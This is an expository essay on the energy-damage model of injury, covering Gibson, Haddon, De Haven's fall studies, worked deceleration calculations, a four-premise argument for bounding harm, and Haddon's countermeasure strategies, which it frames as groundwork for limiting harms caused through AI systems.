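# The energy-damage model, Haddon's ten countermeasure strategies, and their use for harms caused through AI

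## Injury as a transfer of energy

The energy-damage model describes an injury as damage done when energy reaches the body in an amount, or at a rate, that the body cannot withstand. A fall breaks a hip because the floor stops the body too abruptly, and a stove burns a hand because heat enters the skin faster than it can escape. James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, published the idea in 1961. William Haddon, a public health physician who later became the first head of the US government's highway safety agency, reached it separately at about the same time and later used it to develop ten general strategies for reducing damage. Safety engineers built a theory of barriers on the same idea.

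The model bears on a question wider than injury, which is whether people can limit a harm without knowing every way it might begin. Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, answered that they often can. Pasteurising makes milk safe even if nobody knows which germs were in it. Moving residents away from a burning chemical plant protects them before anyone has identified what is in the smoke, and insulation on a wire protects people who touch it, whatever their reason for touching it. These measures depend on general knowledge, such as that heat kills germs and that rubber does not conduct, but not on the history of the particular event. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, since no one can list in advance everything that an AI system might do wrong. It is far from obvious that Haddon's answer holds there, because much of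 the harm that people suffer through AI systems consists of lost money, stolen data or false beliefs rather than burns and fractures.

A hazard is anything able to cause damage. In the original model, it is a quantity of energy that could reach something vulnerable, such as the energy of water held behind a dam. Likelihood is the chance that a harmful event happens over some period, and severity is how much damage the event does. Most everyday precautions lower the likelihood, and they depend on someone foreseeing how the event would start. A consequence bound is a limit on severity that holds no matter how the event starts.

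Taps in many homes run hot enough to burn a child's skin badly within seconds. Teret and Teret (1995), in *Injury and Injury Control*, compare the possible remedies. Parents can keep the child away from the tap or turn the water heater down so that it delivers nothing above 125°F (about 52°C), or the manufacturer can set that limit at the factory. Once the heater is set, the limit holds whether a toddler turned the tap, an older brother did, or a parent slipped. Water at 125°F will still scald a child who stays in it long enough, but the limit on temperature also limits how fast heat enters the skin, so there is more time before a burn occurs.

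In epidemiology, an injury agent is the thing without which a given kind of injury cannot occur. The term is much older than "AI agent", which means an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or machines as well as answering, and the two have only the word "agent" in common. Most of the early argument about the energy-damage model was about what the injury agent is.

### Chance, carelessness and the loose board

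In the late 1940s, accidents killed about 100,000 people a year in the United States and disabled about ten million, permanently or temporarily. Armstrong (1949) observed in *Accident Prevention* that people had generally accepted these losses as more or less inevitable. This acceptance was sustained by beliefs that accidents happened by chance, or that the victim was accident-prone, careless or, in the oldest version, paying for a sin. Teret and Teret blame these ideas for holding back scientific work on injury. An event can hardly be both pure luck and the victim's own fault, but in practice both beliefs left nobody other than the victim with anything to do.

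Blaming injuries on carelessness suggested a remedy, which was to urge people to be careful. William Tarrants, an official at the US National Highway Safety Bureau, doubted that this worked. His *Myths and Misconceptions in Traffic Safety* recounts a British study in which researchers hung safety posters in five steel mills, left a sixth without any, and sampled how the workers behaved. General messages such as "always be careful" changed nothing. Only one poster had an effect, a marginal one, and it gave specific advice about a specific danger close to where it hung. Tarrants also recalls the punch press operators of the late nineteenth century who lost fingers between the dies. The cause was plainly human error, but machine guards stopped the amputations by keeping the same error from injuring anyone. Talk of carelessness tends to confuse what started an event with what would have prevented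 the damage.

The belief that injuries happen by chance had well-known mathematical support. Horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry fit the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events that occur at a constant average rate. Haddon replied, half joking, that neither cavalry, nor Prussian warriors, nor the men among them who worked near horses were scattered at random over the world. Which trooper a horse kicked in a given year may well have been a matter of luck, but the risk still followed a pattern across the population. Someone who wants fewer kicks can act on that pattern without knowing who will be kicked.

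John Gordon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, proposed in *The Epidemiology of Accidents* (1949) that injuries behave as infectious diseases do, with outbreaks, seasons, long-term trends, and different rates in town and country and among rich and poor. *From monocausality to systems thinking*, a review of causal ideas in research on sports injury, recounts how he compared a typhoid outbreak in a troupe of circus performers with a nightclub fire. In both, the cases bunched sharply at the start. Gordon also applied to injuries the epidemiologists' scheme in which a disease has three contributing sources. The host is the person who falls ill, the agent is what produces the illness, and the environment is everything around the two that brings them together or keeps them apart. For malaria, the host is the villager, the agent is the parasite Plasmodium, and the environment includes the climate, the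 standing water and the state of the windows.

When Gordon applied the scheme to a fall at home, he had to identify the equivalent of the parasite. He chose the loose board that the person tripped on, and in another example he chose a glass-panelled door. The board was a natural choice because an investigator seeking an agent looks for something outside the victim that the victim encountered just before the damage. The board can also be repaired.

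Haddon thought it was plainly a mistake to call the loose board an agent. To epidemiologists, an agent is something whose action is necessary to produce a specific kind of damage, as the parasite is for malaria. A loose board isn't necessary for a broken wrist, since people also break their wrists slipping on ice or falling off ladders. It is one item in the surroundings that happened to set off one fall. If the board counts as an agent, so do the ice and the ladder, and the list of agents becomes endless, with each one needing its own countermeasure. Gordon had shown that epidemiology could be used to study injuries, but his account lacked a true agent, the one element that had made epidemiology powerful.

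B. G. King came closer in the same year. He suggested that accidents become more frequent as various stresses on people increase, and by Haddon's account his list of stresses included essentially every factor that later turned out to be an injury agent. The list also included ageing, disease and poor nutrition, which are characteristics of the host. They make a person easier to injure but don't cause injury by themselves. King had no test for separating them from the agents.

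### Gibson's argument

Gibson supplied the test in a chapter of a 1961 conference volume, and Haddon reproduces the chapter's central passage. In *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, a history of the field from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, however, Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues date the argument to 1959.

People are constantly exposed to gravitational, mechanical, radiant, thermal and chemical energy. Some ranges of this energy stimulate the sense organs, some make the body adjust, and some injure it. For example, a warm room feels warm, a hot one causes sweating, and a hotplate raises a blister. The energy that lets someone see, hear or keep warm therefore does damage at another strength, so injury does not come from a special class of harmful things. Between those strengths there is an injury threshold, the amount or rate of energy transfer below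 which the body takes no damage.

Gibson then states his main premise, that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." He is claiming that an interchange of energy is necessary for injury, not that it is sufficient, since even a harmless handshake involves one. His second premise, from physics, is that energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. He concludes that the best way to classify the sources of injury is by the form of energy involved, and that such a classification can be exhaustive.

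The inference that the five forms are "exhaustive" is valid. If every injury needs an interchange of energy, and every interchange takes one of five forms, then every injury falls under at least one of them. An explosion falls under two, because it both burns and crushes, but such overlap doesn't make the list incomplete. A physicist might divide energy into four forms or six, and the list would still be short and closed, while a list of the objects on which people hurt themselves would be long and open-ended.

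Gibson also called the classification a most effective one, but the premises do not support that. A classification can be exhaustive and still nearly useless, as sorting injuries by the day of the week would be. He also needs the premise that injuries from the same form of energy can be prevented by the same kinds of protection. This seems true of electricity. Haddon lists the means by which societies have reduced electrical injury (insulation, shielding, fuses, circuit breakers, lines hung out of reach, lower voltages), and none of them depends on why a person came near the current. Mechanical energy is a much more mixed class. It includes bullets, car crashes and falls downstairs, and a padded dashboard does not protect anyone from a bullet. Even so, the damage in all these cases depends on how much energy arrives, how fast it arrives and how much the tissue can take. Hagberg and colleagues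 (1997), writing on definitions in occupational injury, credit Haddon with these variables, along with the quality of the energy. A designer can therefore use the form of energy to identify which physical quantity to consider, but seldom to decide what to build.

### Agent, vehicle and vector

Haddon attended part of the conference for which Gibson wrote, but he had neither heard nor read the paper when he arrived at essentially the same view three months later. He pointed out that medicine first names conditions by how they look, as with three-day fever, infantile paralysis and scurvy. As physicians learn the causes, they regroup the cases and rename them by cause, so that some fevers become *Plasmodium vivax* infections and scurvy becomes vitamin C deficiency. "Injury" is a name of the first kind. The research question was therefore whether injuries could also be divided into groups that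 each have one necessary and specific cause, or whether they had only a mix of contributing circumstances. Haddon concluded that they could be divided by form of energy. Mechanical energy is the agent in a laceration, thermal energy in a burn, and electricity in an electrocution.

Haddon also borrowed the terms "vector" and "vehicle" from epidemiology to account for the rivets, cars and dogs. Epidemiologists call a living carrier of an agent a vector and an inanimate one, such as contaminated milk, a vehicle. A mosquito, for example, carries malaria but is not the agent of malaria. Similarly, an electric line is a vehicle of electricity, a hot rivet is a vehicle of thermal energy, and a moving object is a vehicle of mechanical energy. A poison bottle is a vehicle of its contents. A snake is a vector of its venom, and an animal that tears or crushes is a vector of mechanical energy. Gordon's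 loose board is not a vehicle, because it only starts the fall, and the energy that breaks the wrist comes from the falling body.

Haddon said outright that many preventive measures still have to act on the carriers, both vehicles and vectors, just as malaria control often targets mosquitoes. Correctly identifying the agent gives a standard for judging these measures. A change to a car, a rivet or a dog's muzzle prevents injury to the extent that it keeps the transfer of energy below what the person can withstand. If the transfer stays the same, the change has only made the triggering event less frequent.

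Haddon complained in 1980 that recent publications still confused agent with carrier. The history by Sleet and colleagues similarly describes his best-known analytical table as having a factor called "agent (or vector)", but Haddon had written "vehicle" or "vector".

The parallel with infection has a weakness that Haddon did not dwell on. The world would be better without a parasite, which is foreign to the body, but the body must exchange energy to live. Energy is also everywhere, so it cannot be eradicated as smallpox was. The threshold therefore matters far more for injury than for most infections, because it alone separates harmful energy from ordinary warmth, light and motion.

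### Drowning, frostbite and lead

Gibson's claim that only a transfer of energy can cause injury has obvious exceptions. In drowning, water keeps air out of the lungs. Carbon monoxide displaces oxygen in the blood, and cyanide prevents cells from using the oxygen that reaches them. An acid burn is certainly an injury by chemical energy, but cyanide poisoning is not. A fatal dose of cyanide holds less chemical energy than a mouthful of bread, so the damage is unrelated to the energy delivered.

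Haddon dealt with these cases by adding a second group of agents, substances that interfere with the body's normal exchange of energy. This makes his claim weaker than Gibson's but more accurate. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, are more cautious still. They name mechanical energy as the agent in most injuries, and heat, electricity and ionising radiation as the agents in burns, electrocutions and radiation damage. They describe poisoning and drowning as "analogous categories", for which the principles of prevention closely parallel those for energy. A fence round a swimming pool and a childproof cap on a bottle do the same job as a guard on a machine, but the quantity that a designer has to limit is no longer an amount of energy. For drowning, the threshold is a number of minutes without oxygen, and for carbon monoxide it is a concentration in the air together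 with the time spent breathing it.

Frostbite is awkward for the model in a different way, because energy leaves the body instead of entering it. Gibson's word "interchange" may be broad enough to cover that, but the popular summary of the model, in which too much energy arrives, is not. Haddon classed frostbite with the deficiency diseases. Scurvy comes from the lack of a vitamin and frostbite from the lack of the ambient heat that health requires, and he proposed "negative agents" as a general name for such missing necessities. The term has to be applied narrowly, since almost any harm is made possible by the absence of something. No one would call the absence of body armour the agent of a gunshot wound. Haddon's examples are narrow enough because every body needs heat and vitamin C all the time. His term did not become standard, but the idea did. Teret and Teret report that people in the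 field generally define injury as damage from an acute transfer of energy or from the lack of essentials such as oxygen or heat. The Trauma Survivors Network's *Glossary of Terms*, written for patients, covers suffocation, drowning and cold with a single phrase about blocking the body from using energy.

Lead is clearly a necessary and specific agent, yet most people call its effects a disease. Haddon concluded that the agent could not be what distinguishes an injury from a disease. In a chapter with Susan Baker, he had given two examples of the same agent causing both. A brief exposure to a concentrated toxic gas causes an "injury" to the lungs, while years of exposure to the same gas at low concentration cause a "disease". The same distinction is made for mechanical force on the spine, depending on whether it comes in one large dose or many small ones. The difference is how soon the damage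 appears, so Haddon proposed defining injuries as damage from energy exchanges that becomes manifest within 48 hours. The forces in a car crash act in less than a tenth of a second, and whiplash may take a day or more to appear, so both fall within the definition. Most infections, though not cholera, take longer than two days to appear, as does lead poisoning.

Haddon knew that the line between injury and disease is a convention. In the same paper he allowed that the word injury could usefully cover damage by any necessary and specific agent, however slowly it acts, and he saw no logical reason why speed should decide which harms deserve study. The line also splits at least one of his own categories, since some radiation burns take a week or more to appear on the skin. He suspected that the distinction dates from a time when people could see what falling trees and spears did but not what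 caused illness. His informants confirmed that the distinction exists in 25 languages, including Lithuanian and Yoruba, and one of them reported that Navajo appears to lack it. If injuries unfolded as slowly as smallpox, he thought, the process and the chances to interrupt it would have been obvious long ago. High-speed film made the process visible in crashes, as the microscope had made bacteria visible, and people who watched a crash in slow motion for the first time commonly said that they had never understood what happened in one.

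### A discovery or a definition

After so many adjustments, the claim that injury requires energy may be true only because of how specialists define "injury".

There is a good case for the second. Current definitions of injury include energy. *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control*, an article on mapping software in the field, defines injury as a bodily lesion caused by acute exposure to energy, or by a lack of vital elements, beyond what the body can tolerate. Under that definition, no observation could count against the claim. The handling of hard cases also supports this view. Drowning was included as "interference" and frostbite as a negative agent, while lead was excluded by the 48-hour limit. Langley and Brenner, writing in the journal *Injury Prevention*, report that many textbooks adopt the "energy definition" because it best describes the causes and pathologies "of interest", and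 what interests a profession is partly a matter of choice. A physicist could add that every change in a body, including healing, involves some exchange of energy, so Gibson's premise, read literally, is true of all bodily changes and not just injury.

The case for calling the energy claim a discovery starts with the fact that the definition came after the finding. In 1949 two capable writers had the relevant facts, yet one identified the loose board as the agent and the other mixed agents with infirmities, which would be odd if the question were only about words. Haddon drew a comparison with scurvy. Physicians today define scurvy as a lack of vitamin C, but everyone accepts that the link between the vitamin and bleeding gums was discovered. Medicine regularly turns its discoveries into definitions once it is sure of them. The energy claim also has consequences that could have turned out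 false. If damage in a crash depends on the transfer of energy and on nothing earlier, then a device that softens the transfer should work whatever caused the crash. Baker and Haddon expected airbags and well-designed guardrails to save lives whether the crash began with a drunk, inexperienced or suicidal driver, or with a blowout, failed brakes or ice. Hugh De Haven's earlier studies of people who survived long falls had already suggested that how a body stops matters more than how it came to be falling.

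Both cases are partly right. For fractures, burns, electrocutions and acute radiation damage, the claim is empirical and strong, because it means that damage requires a measurable quantity, and it implies a threshold. The claim can reasonably be extended to drowning, poisoning and cold, because each also has its own necessary factor and threshold. Grouping all of these together as injury is a decision made for the convenience of people who want to prevent them.

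The empirical part of the energy model, rather than its definition of injury, makes it possible to limit harm without knowing what will trigger it. An engineer can limit the damage from a fall because bones break only when the force is large enough. Classing every misfortune as a transfer of energy would not help with this. Limiting another kind of damage in the same way requires finding something the damage cannot occur without, then showing that less of it means less harm.

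## How a limit on energy becomes a limit on harm

The evidence that damage depends on how much mechanical energy arrives, and how fast, began with unlikely survivals. In 1917 two training aircraft of the Canadian Royal Flying Corps collided in mid-air, and the only survivor was Hugh De Haven, a cadet pilot who had studied engineering. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, recounts that De Haven finished his military service collecting the bodies of casualties, and that he repeatedly saw causes of death he thought engineers could have removed. Most people then believed that surviving an aircraft accident was purely a matter of luck.

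### Falls that people survived

De Haven returned to the question in 1935, after he saw a car accident that badly injured the driver's face. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, studied head injuries in hospital patients who had fallen, and clipped newspaper reports of extraordinary falls. In 1942 he published an analysis of eight people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, including his calculations of the forces on each person.

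An extract from Guru Madhavan's book *Applied Minds* on Scroll.in describes one of the eight. A 27-year-old woman jumped from a seventh-floor window, broke through a pine-board roof on the way down, and landed on her head at 40 miles per hour. She cut her scalp, grazed her back and fractured a vertebra in her neck, but survived. De Haven noticed that the roof was more badly damaged than she was.

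De Haven inferred that when a head strikes something at such speeds, either the surface gives way or the skull does. Even a fairly strong sheet of metal will dent and absorb much of the blow. He later recalled working out that a head could be hurt by hitting something solid at 15 mph, but that hitting a surface that dented by five or six inches at 50 mph put less force on it than a slip on ice. Songer, in *History of Injury Epidemiology*, summarises the finding as a rule that injury falls when energy is transferred over more time or a larger area. In Haddon's view, De Haven was the first to realise that the outcome depends on injury thresholds and the conditions of impact rather than on speed itself.

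### The same energy over two distances

A short calculation shows why the dent matters. A body of mass m (in kilograms) moving at speed v (in metres per second) has kinetic energy E = ½mv², in joules. A 70 kg car occupant travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) therefore has about 6.8 kilojoules of kinetic energy. The occupant must lose all of that energy to come to rest, however the crash happens.

The force that stops the occupant acts over a distance d, and force multiplied by distance equals the energy removed. Force is also mass times deceleration, a, so m × a × d = ½mv². The mass cancels, leaving a mean deceleration of a = v²/2d. Engineers usually express this in g, the rate at which gravity changes the speed of a falling object (9.8 m/s every second).

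| Speed | Energy of a 70 kg occupant | Mean deceleration, stopping in 5 cm | Mean deceleration, stopping in 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.4 kJ | 71 g | 7 g |
| 50 km/h | 6.8 kJ | 197 g | 20 g |

In a crash at 50 km/h, an occupant whose chest hits a rigid dashboard might stop in 5 cm, while a belted occupant, who keeps moving forward as the front of the car crumples, might stop in 50 cm. The energy is the same in both cases, but the mean force on the first occupant is ten times greater. Slowing the car to 30 km/h removes nearly two thirds of the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. But an occupant who stops in 5 cm at 30 km/h still undergoes more than three times the deceleration of one who stops in 50 cm at 50 km/h. The amount of energy and the rate at which it is transferred therefore need separate limits, since limiting one may leave the other dangerous.

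For a fall with little air resistance, the formula simplifies to the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance, which gives the mean deceleration in g. A 50-foot fall that ends within an inch averages 600 g, and one that ends within six inches averages 100 g. A modern case report, *35 m Vertical Free Fall*, describes a patient who fell about thirteen storeys and hit the ground-level container of a toilet block at 26.2 m/s, with about 24 kJ of energy, roughly three and a half times that of the occupant at 50 km/h. The patient broke through a roof of thin steel sheet, 10 cm of foam and a layer of chipboard, needed resuscitation, and was well enough to move to a rehabilitation centre after 21 days.

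### Stapp's sled

John Stapp, a US Air Force physician, tested much larger amounts of energy on himself. In December 1954 he sat strapped into a replica of a jet pilot's seat on a sled with nine solid-fuel rockets. The sled ran along rails towards a series of water dams that would stop it (Smithsonian Magazine, 2018). It reached 632 mph in about five seconds and came to rest in 1.4 seconds.

Dividing the change of speed by the time gives a mean deceleration of about 21 g. The peak was about twice that. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *December 10, 1954* and the Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 10, 1954* both give 40 g, while Air Force Magazine's *Stapp's "Eyes-Out" Sled Rides* (2011) gives 46.2 g. A 70 kg person at that speed has roughly 400 times the energy of the occupant at 50 km/h. The mean deceleration was still about the same as in the 50 cm stop, because the sled took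 some 200 metres to slow down.

Baker and Haddon reported that Stapp had no permanent injury, and they took this as confirmation of De Haven's work. But Leonard David, a columnist at Space.com, lists bruises, blisters and temporary blindness from the run, and over 29 rides Stapp also suffered cracked ribs, broken wrists and bleeding in the retina. His body was evidently close to its threshold. Haddon's own example was an astronaut, who receives a huge amount of mechanical energy from a rocket, but slowly enough that it doesn't harm a healthy adult.

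### Why a threshold is more than one number

A person has many thresholds for injury. PBS's *All About G Forces* explains that tolerance depends on the direction, size and duration of the force, and that people withstand forces from front to back much better than from head to toe. *Study of Human Impact Tolerance Using Investigations and Simulations of Free-Falls* found that a head-first fall of more than 10 feet onto a rigid surface can be expected to fracture the skull, while an adult who lands feet first will probably break the pelvis only in a fall of more than 30 feet. The same study estimated that some children under eight would suffer only moderate, reversible injury from a peak of 350 g if it lasted no more than three milliseconds.

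The injury threshold also varies from person to person. Haddon pointed out that haemophilia, inherited brittle bones and bone loss after menopause all lower it. According to Ramsey, the chief medical examiner of New York was still objecting in 1941 that nobody could generalise about injury because no two humans are alike. This would be a serious problem for predicting what each person will suffer, but a designer can set a safe limit based on the most fragile person likely to be present, which gives everyone sturdier some margin.

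De Haven's evidence is poorly suited to setting such a limit, because he studied only people who had survived. Snyder (1963), in *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall*, extended the method to 137 people who had survived falls of up to 275 feet, but also left out those who died. A case report, *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, cites a study of 287 falls in which everyone who fell eight storeys or more died, and describes a rock climber who survived a fall several times that height. A few survivors are enough to show that such impacts don't always kill, but promising safety requires evidence of the smallest transfer of energy that has hurt anybody.

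### Four premises

With thresholds in hand, it is possible to say exactly when a limit on energy gives a consequence bound. The argument has four premises.

1. All harm of the kind in question requires a certain quantity to reach the target.
2. No more than a known amount of it, L, can reach the target.
3. Harm does not fall as the amount rises, and the size of the harm at L is known.
4. The limit holds in every condition, including faults and misuse.

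It follows that no event can do more harm of that kind than an amount L can. Let H(q) be the worst harm that an amount q can do. If q never exceeds L, and H never falls as q rises, then H(q) is at most H(L). If L is below the injury threshold, H(L) is zero. This limit holds whatever started the event. The quantity could also be something other than energy, such as litres of a poison or the money an AI agent can spend.

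Suppose an electric cart carries linen around a hospital. It weighs 200 kg when loaded, and its motor and gears cannot drive it faster than 6 km/h. At that speed it has about 280 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a 70 kg person gains by falling 40 cm. If the four premises hold, the impact can do no more damage than 280 joules can do, whether a porter steered badly, a sensor failed or a visitor started the cart for fun.

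Without the first premise, harm can come by another route. For example, the cart's battery might catch fire, and the limit on speed does not prevent burns. The bound on impact injuries still holds, but it does not cover all the harm that the cart can do.

The second premise fails if porters may load the cart without limit, since its energy depends on its mass as well as its speed. It also fails if the cart pins someone against a wall and the motor keeps pushing, because the battery then supplies more energy than the 280 joules the cart arrived with.

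The third premise has two parts, that harm never falls as the amount rises and that the harm at the limit is known. The first part can fail for anything the body needs, such as heat. A very low cap on a heater's output prevents burns but may leave an elderly resident dangerously cold in winter. The worst harm then occurs well below the cap, so knowing the harm at the cap does not show how bad the harm can get. The second part fails when more is always worse, so that the limit does put a ceiling on harm, but nobody knows how high that ceiling is. Aircraft designers were in that position before the work of De Haven and Stapp.

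When people differ in how much energy they can withstand, often only the risk of harm at a given limit is known. In *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety*, Davis puts a pedestrian's risk below 10% when the car is travelling at less than 30 km/h, and at about 50% at 45 km/h. He calls this the risk of "bodily injury", although the figures are more believable as risks of death. The car's energy little more than doubles between those speeds, while the risk rises at least fivefold. Holding every car to 30 km/h would therefore limit the chance that a given collision kills a pedestrian, but one with fragile bones could still be killed. It would also not limit the number of collisions. A limit on the harm from each event limits the total harm only if something also limits the number of events.

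The fourth premise is usually the hardest to guarantee. If the cart's motor comes out of gear on a ramp, gravity can take it to 20 km/h, and its energy rises elevenfold. A limit that holds only on level floors is still worth having because it makes severe collisions rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. The same is true of a speed limit that exists only on a road sign. A household's heater set to 125°F likewise depends on its thermostat, which can stick.

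The water heater's setting caps only the rate at which heat enters the skin, so anyone estimating the harm at the limit has to assume the longest plausible time in the water. If a limit caps only the total amount of energy, they have to assume that it arrives at the most damaging rate.

### The spark and the gas

A reliable limit on energy can fail to limit harm if it applies only to the trigger and not to the energy released. A spark of less than a thousandth of a joule can ignite methane mixed with air. A cubic metre of methane releases roughly 35 million joules when it burns, more than ten billion times the energy of the spark. If an engineer guaranteed that no switch in a building could produce a spark above a thousandth of a joule, a spark within that limit could still ignite leaked methane, and the size of the explosion would depend on how much gas had leaked.

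The argument's first premise is false here, because the energy that burns people comes from the gas and the spark's energy need not reach anyone. If the engineer also counts the gas's energy, the first premise is true, but the second is false unless something limits how much gas can collect. A true bound has to cover every store of energy that the event could release.

Limiting the trigger's energy can still be worthwhile. A switch that can never produce enough energy to ignite the gas will never cause an explosion, but it doesn't reduce the size of an explosion started another way, such as by a match. Keeping less gas in the building reduces the size of the explosion whatever ignites it.

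Stores of this kind are easy to overlook. The hospital cart, like Gordon's loose board, can start a fall. It delivers at most 280 joules in the collision, but if it knocks over a standing patient whose centre of gravity drops by 90 cm, the fall releases about 600 more. The fall may break a hip that the collision alone would only have bruised. So the 280-joule figure does not limit the harm from being hit by the cart, even when the gears work perfectly. Information can also be a trigger, since a forged instruction to open a valve carries almost no energy but can release the energy stored behind the valve.

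### Protection against unknown causes

Haddon used pasteurisation, evacuation and insulation to make a more modest claim than the bounding argument, that reductions in damage "can often be achieved without exhaustive knowledge of their exact causes". He was right about all three, but a measure can work regardless of what started the event and still not limit how much damage can occur. For example, the airbags that Baker and Haddon favoured work in a wide range of frontal and front-corner collisions, but they do not limit the direction or speed of a crash.

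Pasteurisation greatly reduces the number of germs in milk, but some bacterial spores survive the heat, and new germs can get in afterwards. Unlike energy, germs also multiply. The second premise therefore fails over time, because a dairy that leaves only a few germs in the milk has not limited how many there will be when someone drinks it.

Evacuation comes closer to putting a bound on harm. Residents beyond the furthest point the smoke can reach are not harmed by it, whatever it contains. But to choose the distance, the authorities need an upper estimate of how much the plant stores and how far the worst of it could drift. They can act without knowing which chemical is burning only if they know enough about the quantities. The bound also covers only the people who left in time.

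Intact insulation on a live wire stops the current, but if it cracks, a person who touches the wire is exposed to the full voltage. Insulation therefore makes shocks rarer but not milder. Lowering the voltage, which Haddon also listed among the protections against electricity, makes the shock itself less severe. The current through a body is the voltage divided by the body's resistance. At a resistance of 1,000 ohms, a 230-volt supply drives 230 milliamperes through the body, which can stop the heart, while a 12-volt supply drives 12 milliamperes, which is painful but far less dangerous. Someone standing in water may have a much lower resistance, so the designer has to use the lowest plausible value. The calculated limit on current then holds whether or not the wire is insulated, but it protects only against shock. A 12-volt car battery can still heat a metal ring enough to burn the finger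 inside it.

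## Haddon's ten strategies, one by one

Haddon sorted every way of reducing damage into ten strategies. Lowering a voltage is an example of one, and insulating a wire is an example of another. He began developing the list in 1962 and published its mature form in 1970 in a short article, "On the Escape of Tigers", in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's magazine *Technology Review*. The *American Journal of Public Health* ran an edited version as an editorial the same year. A zoo can apply all ten strategies to a tiger. The first is not to have a tiger, a later one is to keep it from escaping, and the last includes surgery and physiotherapy for a keeper it has mauled.

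### From energy to hazards of every kind

The 1970 article dealt with transfers of energy that damage living or inanimate structures, so the list covered buildings as well as people from the start. *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* (Haddon, 1973) presented the analysis in the *Journal of Trauma* and kept the energy wording. Its abstract mentions four case studies, on broken thigh bones among the elderly, burns, drownings, and mob damage to the White House or another building. It also extends the approach to pollutants, drugs and microorganisms, whose harms the word "energy" describes poorly.

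In 1980 Haddon extended his strategies from energy to hazards of every kind. The first strategy changed from "preventing the marshalling of the energy in the first place" in the 1973 paper (quoted in Runyan and Baker, 2009, *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*) to preventing the creation of the hazard. The hazards included germs, poisons, fibres, oil spills, whalers, and governments that wage war. Haddon described the new strategies as derived from the old ones but not identical to them.

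In the energy version, the tiger is a vector and the hazard is the mechanical energy of its jaws and paws, whereas in the 1980 version the tiger itself can be the hazard. The 1980 version is easier to apply, but "hazard" has no unit, as energy does. Anyone who wants to limit harm by reducing the amount of a hazard needs a quantity to measure. The 1980 examples of reducing the amount still have one (vehicle speed, the lead content of paint, the mining of asbestos), but it is hard to see what the quantity would be for a government that wages war.

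Later authors often mix the versions. Jensen's *Risk Reduction Strategies* (2007) printed the 1980 list but cited the two 1973 papers for it, although he distinguishes the versions elsewhere in the article. The ninth strategy is to start countering the damage that the environmental hazard has done, which Jensen shortened to damage done "by the environment". His later paper, *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, changed this to damage done to the environment. A reader could take that to mean cleaning up a chemical spill, but Haddon's examples involve rescues and severed limbs. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* (2017), an article for military medics, combines the premise that injuries are largely due to energy exchanges with the 1980 wording about hazards.

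### Making less of the hazard

In the 1980 version, the first strategy is to prevent the creation of the hazard, which keeps its amount at zero. Haddon's examples include not producing plutonium. A zoo applies the strategy by keeping no tigers. Runyan and Baker value the strategy because it makes people ask whether dangerous products such as all-terrain vehicles, certain handguns and cigarettes have to exist at all.

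Preventing the creation of a hazard reduces only that hazard to zero. In *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls*, Jensen, Patton and colleagues (2005) had students sort safety measures from industry and mining into the first nine strategies. Replacing diesel forklift trucks with battery-powered ones went under preventing creation, since a battery truck emits no carbon monoxide. The same table also has an entry for the flammable gases that forklift batteries release while charging.

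The second strategy is to reduce the amount of hazard created. One of Haddon's examples is putting less lead in paint. A zoo applies this strategy if it keeps one tiger instead of five, because at most one tiger can then escape. Unlike a zoo with no tigers, it still has to know what its tiger could do.

### Keeping it in, or letting it out slowly

The third strategy is to prevent the release of a hazard that already exists. Haddon's examples include timbering a mine roof so that the rock stays up. In the zoo example, this is the lock on the cage, which can keep the five tigers from getting out but doesn't reduce their number.

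The fourth strategy is to change how fast a hazard leaves its source, or where it goes. At the zoo, a passage just wide enough for one tiger could lead from the dens to a walled yard, so that escaping tigers would come out one at a time into a place the keepers had chosen.

This strategy is easy to confuse with reducing the amount, and Haddon's examples add to the confusion because he put lower vehicle speeds under reducing the amount and brakes under modifying the release. The two strategies differ in how much energy exists at the start. A car that cannot exceed 30 km/h never has much kinetic energy. A faster car has several times as much, and good brakes only control how it loses that energy.

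Shutoff valves are another of his examples of modifying release, and they show why a limit on rate may not limit the total. Suppose a tank holds 10,000 litres of acid and its outlet passes at most 5 litres a minute. If someone closes the valve after ten minutes, 50 litres have escaped. If nobody notices, the tank empties in about 33 hours, and the narrow outlet has only delayed the loss. A smaller tank would have limited the loss even if nobody closed the valve.

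### Distance and barriers

The fifth strategy is to separate the hazard from the target in time or space. In 1970 Haddon illustrated it with the evacuation of the Bikini islanders before nuclear tests, with sidewalks, and with power lines hung out of reach. The strategy works by preventing contact. If keepers clean the tiger's yard only while the tiger is shut in its night den, they never meet it, even though it is loose in the yard at other times and could easily injure them.

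In the 1973 text, which Runyan and Baker reproduce, Haddon remarks that separation is "in a sense also concerned with rate-of-release modification". He probably had in mind cases like traffic lights. Holding back cars resembles controlling a release, but it protects pedestrians by having them and the cars use the crossing at different times. Haddon also classed lightning rods as separation. Changing where the current goes resembles modifying its spatial distribution, but it protects the house by keeping the current away from the timber.

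The sixth strategy puts a material barrier between the hazard and the target, as a surgeon's gloves do. A glass wall protects a visitor even when a tiger is right on the other side. Separation, the previous strategy, would protect a visitor half a mile away without any glass.

Barriers also resemble the measures that prevent release. Haddon put the impounding of nuclear waste under preventing release but containment structures under barriers. A reactor's containment building mainly acts on radioactive material that has already escaped from the fuel and the vessel, whereas impounded waste has not been released. Classifying a cage is partly arbitrary, because the bars both keep the tiger in its proper place and separate it from the public. If a zoo counts any exit from the den as a release, the den door prevents release and the outer fence is a barrier.

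### Milder hazards and tougher targets

The seventh strategy, modifying relevant basic qualities of the hazard, covers very mixed measures. Haddon's examples are drugs altered to have fewer side effects, roadside poles that break away when a car hits them, and crib slats spaced too narrowly to strangle a child. In each case the amount of the hazard can stay the same. A car hits a breakaway pole with as much energy as it would a rigid one, but the pole gives way instead of stopping the car within a few centimetres. Likewise, when a vet sedates a tiger before examining it, the tiger is still in the room, but most of what makes it dangerous is gone.

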